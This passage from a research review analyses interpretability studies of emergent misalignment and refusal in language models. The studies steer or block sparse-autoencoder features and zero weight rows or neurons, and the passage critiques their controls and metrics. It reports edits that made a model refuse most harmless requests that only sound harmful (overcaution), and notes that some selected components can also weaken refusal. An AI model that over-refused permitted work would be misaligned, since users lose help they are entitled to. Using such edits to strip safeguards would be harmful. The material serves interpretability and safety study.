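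The strength of steering can change what a feature appears to do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that activates on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature reduced this to zero, and at an intermediate strength the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. They also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A limit on incoherent answers, like the 10% in the misalignment studies, therefore depends on how well the grader detects incoherence.

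Steering one feature at a time also does not show what several features do together. In the same model, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled them with placeholder text.

Finally, a steering effect needs a suitable control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to make a Qwen model less sycophantic, and adjusted every control direction to disturb neutral text by the same amount. The intended direction had an effect of 4.23, while 95% of 320 random directions had effects below 2.35 and none reached 4.23. This test is easy to pass, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given direction. When Luo and colleagues built controls from the same pairs of answers with the "good" and "bad" labels randomly swapped, the 95% mark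 rose to 4.12 and four controls exceeded the real direction. All four were closely aligned with the real direction, so they aren't evidence that an unrelated direction would have worked as well. The comparison with typical random features in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies is probably closer to the easy test. It shows that their features have unusually strong effects, but not how specific those features are to misalignment.

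### Blocking features during training

Another way to judge a list of features is to stop them from changing while the model trains. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B, first by how much their activation changed and then by steering them in both directions. They then trained the model on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of the 20 moved in the harmful direction. This tests whether ordinary training relies on the features, which steering a finished model cannot show.

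Without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but also made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalizing these features also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, an intermediate penalty removed 93% of the misalignment, while the models still learned to give the bad advice itself almost as well. Blocking random features, or those with the largest activation changes, removed less of the misalignment or none. This result supports the steering step more directly than another steering test would.

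With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on a model trained this way and found new features in the same layer that could steer misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower. The original features therefore seem to have been the easiest way for a short training run to produce misalignment, and longer training could produce it through other features when those were blocked.

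## Weight rows and features credited with refusal

Like misalignment, refusal of harmful requests doesn't seem to depend on a single set of components. Much of the evidence comes from *Faithfulness to Refusal*, which researchers at Lexsi Labs published in July 2026. It tests seven ways to rank the rows of a model's weight matrices, first on general language ability and then on refusal.

### Removing the rows that a score ranks lowest

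A row of a weight matrix holds the weights that produce one of the matrix's outputs, so setting the row to zero makes that output zero. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows, and the researchers ranked them all together, once by each of seven methods. One ranking was random. Magnitude is the average absolute weight in the row. Wanda, a score from research on shrinking models, multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input and sums the results. Mean activation is the row's average absolute output. The other three are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and the average of a row's ranks under those two.

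For each score, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and, separately, the highest-ranked 30%, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest rows should raise perplexity only a little, while zeroing the highest should raise it a lot. To measure stability, the researchers computed each ranking from 8 texts and again from 128, and took the Spearman correlation between the two.

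These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact.

| Score | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
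| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Magnitude | uses no text | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Random | uses no text | 762,286 | 645,432 |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows that mean activation ranked as unimportant raised perplexity slightly above that. Removing the 30% of rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest did far less damage, but perplexity still rose to 98, nine times the intact model's, and average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67% to 38%, so even those rows include many that the model's performance depends on.

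The audit summarises each score by subtracting the first perplexity from the second, which can hide a failure. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, removing the rows that mean activation scored lowest raised perplexity to 93,828, against 603 for integrated gradients. Mean activation still looks twice as good by the audit's summary, with a difference of 1.67 million against 0.82 million. Subtracting the logarithms instead, which amounts to comparing losses, gives 2.9 for mean activation and 7.2 for integrated gradients. On this measure, the three attribution scores beat the other four in all five models the researchers tested.

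### Stable rankings of the wrong rows

The two most stable scores in the table also did the most damage of the five that use text. They are probably stable because they depend mostly on the weights, or on how active a row is in general, and neither changes much from one text to another. Checking split-half reliability would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid ranking. They have strong evidence that it is not sufficient, but weaker evidence that it is not necessary. Even LRP, the least stable score, had a correlation of 0.91, so none of the scores was unstable enough to show whether an unstable ranking can be valid.

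Some safety research papers use stability as evidence. *NeST* (2026) selects safety neurons by their weights in a probe. It reports an average Jaccard overlap of 90% between the neurons selected from two harmful datasets, and suggests that these neurons reflect general recognition of harm and refusal. The overlap shows that the choice between these two datasets hardly affects the selection. But in the Lexsi Labs audit, the rows ranked lowest by mean activation overlapped by 94% between Wikipedia and general web text.

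The choice of layers explains much of attribution's success. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of rows from each layer as the attribution method had, but chose them at random. With LRP's layer counts, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. LRP's whole advantage over random removal at the low end of its ranking could therefore come from how many rows it takes from each layer. For integrated gradients, the control gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own rows, so the choice of rows within layers mattered. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern for both methods.

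When the researchers removed only the rows that both methods ranked in their lowest 30%, perplexity was 10.7, almost the same as in the intact model. Judging from the reported overlaps, this set contains about 20% of all rows, so part of the benefit comes from removing fewer rows. But removing 20% of rows by the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 30, so the number of rows removed doesn't fully explain the difference.

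In the audit, the researchers also argue that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal, because removing those that only LRP ranked low gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the combined ranking. This comparison looks unfair because the LRP-only rows should make up about 10% of all rows, and removing 10% by the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 16.

### Zeroing rows to make a model refuse

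For the refusal test, the researchers used pairs of harmful requests and similar harmless ones on five topics: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. They compared the model's logits for words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". Attribution then estimated how strongly each row pushed towards compliance. After converting these estimates to ranks between 0 and 1 within each layer, they computed

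row score = rank on harmful requests − rank on harmless requests − λ × rank for ordinary text,

where the last term protects rows that the model needs for language in general. With λ at 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 scores 0.40. They zeroed the highest-scoring rows, which should be those that hold refusal back on harmful requests in particular.

The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Before the edits, the model refused 49% of the harmful hate requests. It also refused about 30% of requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and solved 51% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In cells with two figures, the first is for the hate edit and the second for the crime edit.

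| Rows chosen by | Hate requests refused | Crime requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Points lost in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82% | 91% | 78%, 88% | 22, 32 |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 84% | 81%, 66% | 27, 34 |
| Both combined | 85% | 95% | 83%, 87% | 26, 31 |
| Random | 38% | 30% | 46%, 46% | 43, 50 |
| Mean activation | 12% | 8% | 19%, 16% | 38, 21 |

Removing the weight rows picked by any of the three attribution scores raised refusal, while removing those picked by mean activation lowered it. The researchers explain that mean activation picks very active rows, including some that support refusal. Removing rows at random also lowered refusal of hate requests, from 49% to 38%.

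The researchers then tested whether LRP had merely found the right layers by zeroing three random sets of rows, each with the same number of rows in each layer as LRP's set. On average, these sets produced refusal rates of 27% on hate and 26% on crime, compared with 81% and 93% for LRP's rows in the same run. LRP's choice of rows within layers therefore mattered, unlike in the language test. The LRP settings were the best of 36 combinations of λ and list size, which probably inflates its results a little but cannot explain a gap of more than 50 points. The researchers ran this control only for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, so other rows in the layers chosen by integrated gradients might have worked as well as the rows it chose.

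### Over-refusal and lost ability

After the attribution edits for hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones, but 66–88% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but sound harmful. After the LRP edit for hate, it refused 78% of these look-alikes and 82% of harmful hate requests. The edit therefore seems to make the model refuse whatever sounds harmful rather than recognise harm better, and testing only the paired requests would not have revealed this.

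Perplexity was also a poor indicator of the lost ability, rising by only two to four points while accuracy in mathematics fell from 51% to between 17% and 29%. Editing random rows reduced accuracy even more, although these edits changed at most half as many rows as the LRP edits. The loss is therefore not specific to the rows selected by attribution.

It was harder to make the model refuse medical and legal requests. Zeroing 10% of rows, selected with LRP, led it to refuse 74% of medical and 48% of legal requests, and it could then solve none of the mathematics problems. The researchers attribute this to the number of rows these topics require, not to the method. But zeroing 1% of rows selected with integrated gradients gave refusal rates of 58% and 54%, and the model kept some of its mathematical ability, so the method seems to matter as well.

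The better method also depended on the model. On the two smaller LLaMA models, integrated gradients beat LRP in nine of ten comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 77% to 41% on adult content in the 3B model. LRP's refusal rates on hate and crime in these models were 69–81%. On LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method won five of ten comparisons, and in Qwen LRP led by 6 points on hate and 7 on crime. The researchers suggest that a method works best when it favours the layers where the model computes refusal. This is plausible, but they compared which layers the methods favour in only two models.

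### Many sets of rows can raise refusal

For every model and topic, the top 1% of rows under LRP and integrated gradients had a Jaccard overlap of only 3–6%. For lists of equal length, this means 6 to 11 shared rows in every 100, not 3 to 6 as the audit states, compared with 1 expected by chance. The lists are mostly different, yet both methods can raise refusal.

This is good evidence against a unique set of "refusal rows", but it doesn't show that entirely separate sets would work. For hate in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two top-1% lists share about 1,500 rows, and those could account for much of the effect. A researcher could test this by zeroing the shared rows and each method's remaining rows separately. The top-1% lists also differ from the sets of rows actually zeroed for hate, which were 2% of rows with LRP and 0.5% with integrated gradients.

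The researchers call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it is enough to raise refusal. In work on circuits, sufficiency is instead tested by removing everything outside the set. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test necessity, so the unedited model may refuse through a mechanism in which these rows play little part.

Other work also suggests that refusal can be controlled in several ways. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4–0.6. They steered Gemma-2-9B with each direction on a test set, half of which it normally refuses. Every direction raised refusal to 92–100% on prompts it should refuse and to 93–100% on harmless ones. Because the model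 refused nearly everything, the rates could hardly differ between directions, so their similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The SAE features provide better evidence, since some were among the top features for many kinds of refusal, while others appeared for only one or a few.

A search can also miss components because stronger ones hide them. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) repeated its search for safety neurons in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, and found 76, then 22, then 7 neurons in successive rounds. *ApproxBrain* (2026) likewise found that sufficient circuits are generally not unique in simulations of biological neural wiring.

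### Refusing or only sounding like a refusal

The Lexsi Labs researchers point out a weakness in their refusal test. They chose weight rows by how much each row affected the opening words of refusals, and the classifier that graded the answers is also sensitive to refusal phrases. A model that had learned only to sound as if it were refusing could do well on both measures.

The researchers consider this unlikely because the edits also raised refusal on SorryBench, a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm. But the same classifier graded those answers, so the benchmark tests whether the effect extends to new topics, not whether the refusals are genuine. The classifier's grades were based on the whole answer, which should help somewhat. The researchers say the definitive check would be a grader that depends less on standard phrases.

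*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how large the difference can be for another kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it doesn't know a fact. On 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, pushing the model's activations along a refusal direction made up to 100% of answers open like a refusal, typically with "As of". A grader that read the full answers judged only 30% to be refusals, because many went on to answer the question. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, produced about the same rate.

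Counting openings would therefore have overstated refusal about threefold in this model. The gap may be smaller in other models. With the strongest push in Gemma 2 2B, all answers opened like refusals and the grader judged 87% of them to be refusals. That push, however, was many times the normal size of the activations.

### Rules for choosing refusal features

Researchers who study SAE features instead of weight rows also use several rules, and each rewards something different. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared four:

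- *Activation difference* favours features that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones.
- *Similarity* favours features whose direction is closest to the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request.
- *Attribution* favours features with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer.
- *Similarity, then attribution* keeps the most similar features in each layer and ranks only those by attribution.

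Yeo and colleagues prefer the last rule because a refusal is longer than one word. They found that without the first step, attribution often picked irrelevant features that only affect the choice between two opening words. But the first step also excludes any feature that affects refusal without pointing in the refusal direction.

Joad and colleagues instead score each feature by the difference in its firing rates. They take the share of correctly refused harmful prompts on which the feature is active and subtract the same share for harmless prompts that the model answered. This equals the mean difference when each activation is counted only as on or off, so, unlike an ordinary mean difference, it doesn't favour features with large activations.

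Researchers can apply similarity to whole heads and layers as well. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) takes the difference r꜀ between a component's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts and projects it onto the refusal direction r:

contribution = (r꜀ · r) / ‖r‖².

This score measures how much the component contributes to the direction, and it is negative when the component writes against the direction. Unlike cosine similarity, it grows with the size of the output, but it doesn't measure the component's effect on the answer. *COSMIC* (2025) uses similarity to choose layers, keeping the 10% where activations on harmful and harmless prompts are least alike.

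Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, argue that probe weights are a poor way to find safety neurons. A layer has far more neurons than the researcher has prompts, so many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and a high weight may belong to a neuron that is important for everything. They test each neuron separately and limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They then compute

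ρ = (μᵤ − μₛ) / (μₕ − μₛ),

where μₕ, μₛ and μᵤ are the neuron's average activations on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and exam questions. If these are 3, 1 and 2.5, then ρ is 0.75. They discard neurons with ρ above 0.5, because these are also very active on ordinary tasks, and rank the rest by AUROC.

The 5% limit applies to the share of selected neurons whose activation doesn't differ between harmful and harmless prompts, so many of the selected neurons could still have no effect on refusal. Zhao and colleagues also note that almost every neuron differs significantly, so the test can't exclude many.

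*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) narrows down the features, steers with each one that remains, and keeps the most effective. This measures the effect on the output directly, but the paper scores refusal with a fixed list of phrases, so it may select a feature that changes only the wording.

Kazei ranked 32,768 features by the refusal direction's own encoding, by similarity to that direction and by activation difference. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings. Steering with it changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening on all 30 test questions, so the feature the rankings agreed on was effective. But a feature associated with apologies was active on 97% of refusals and in the top 20 of all three rankings, and steering with it never produced an apology.

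Several studies report that intervening on components chosen by such rules can also weaken refusal, though Yeo and colleagues found that choosing by similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma.

### What a claim about a refusal feature should state

A claim such as "this is the refusal feature" means little without the score and the dataset used to select the feature. The dataset includes the harmless prompts, since they determine which features score as specific to refusal. Readers also need to know whether the researchers tested the features on new prompts. When Yeo and colleagues compared selection rules, they chose features separately for each test prompt, so their results show what a rule can find but not whether the same features work on other prompts.

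The ranking rarely provides a cut-off, so the choice of one matters. Zhao and colleagues simply keep the top 1,000 or 2,500 neurons in most of their models. Joad and colleagues tried lists of 1 to 15 features and kept 10, because steering worked best near that number.

A control should match the selected components in number and in layer. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares its safety components with the same number of random heads and neurons, but draws them from anywhere in the rest of the network. That may not be enough, because in the Lexsi Labs language test, random rows drawn in LRP's layer proportions gave a perplexity of 459, while those drawn from the whole network gave 762,286. For steering, the control should also match the steering strength. Kazei found that random directions changed little at moderate strengths, but one of them changed many answers at a very high strength.

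The claim should also report any increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, any loss of abilities such as mathematics, and whether the researchers tested necessity. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports testing 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B for both necessity and sufficiency, with random neurons from the same layers as a control. However, it measured necessity by the gap between the logits of refusal words and agreement words, and used only six harmless prompts to test whether the neurons could induce refusal.

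Zeroing the 2% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B with the highest contrastive LRP scores raised refusal on 500 hate requests from 49% to 82%, while zeroing random rows in the same layers gave 27%. The LRP edit also raised refusal of harmless look-alike requests from about 30% to 78% and lowered math accuracy from 51% to 29%. Saying only that "these rows control refusal" would omit these side effects and the fact that the researchers did not test whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on those rows.
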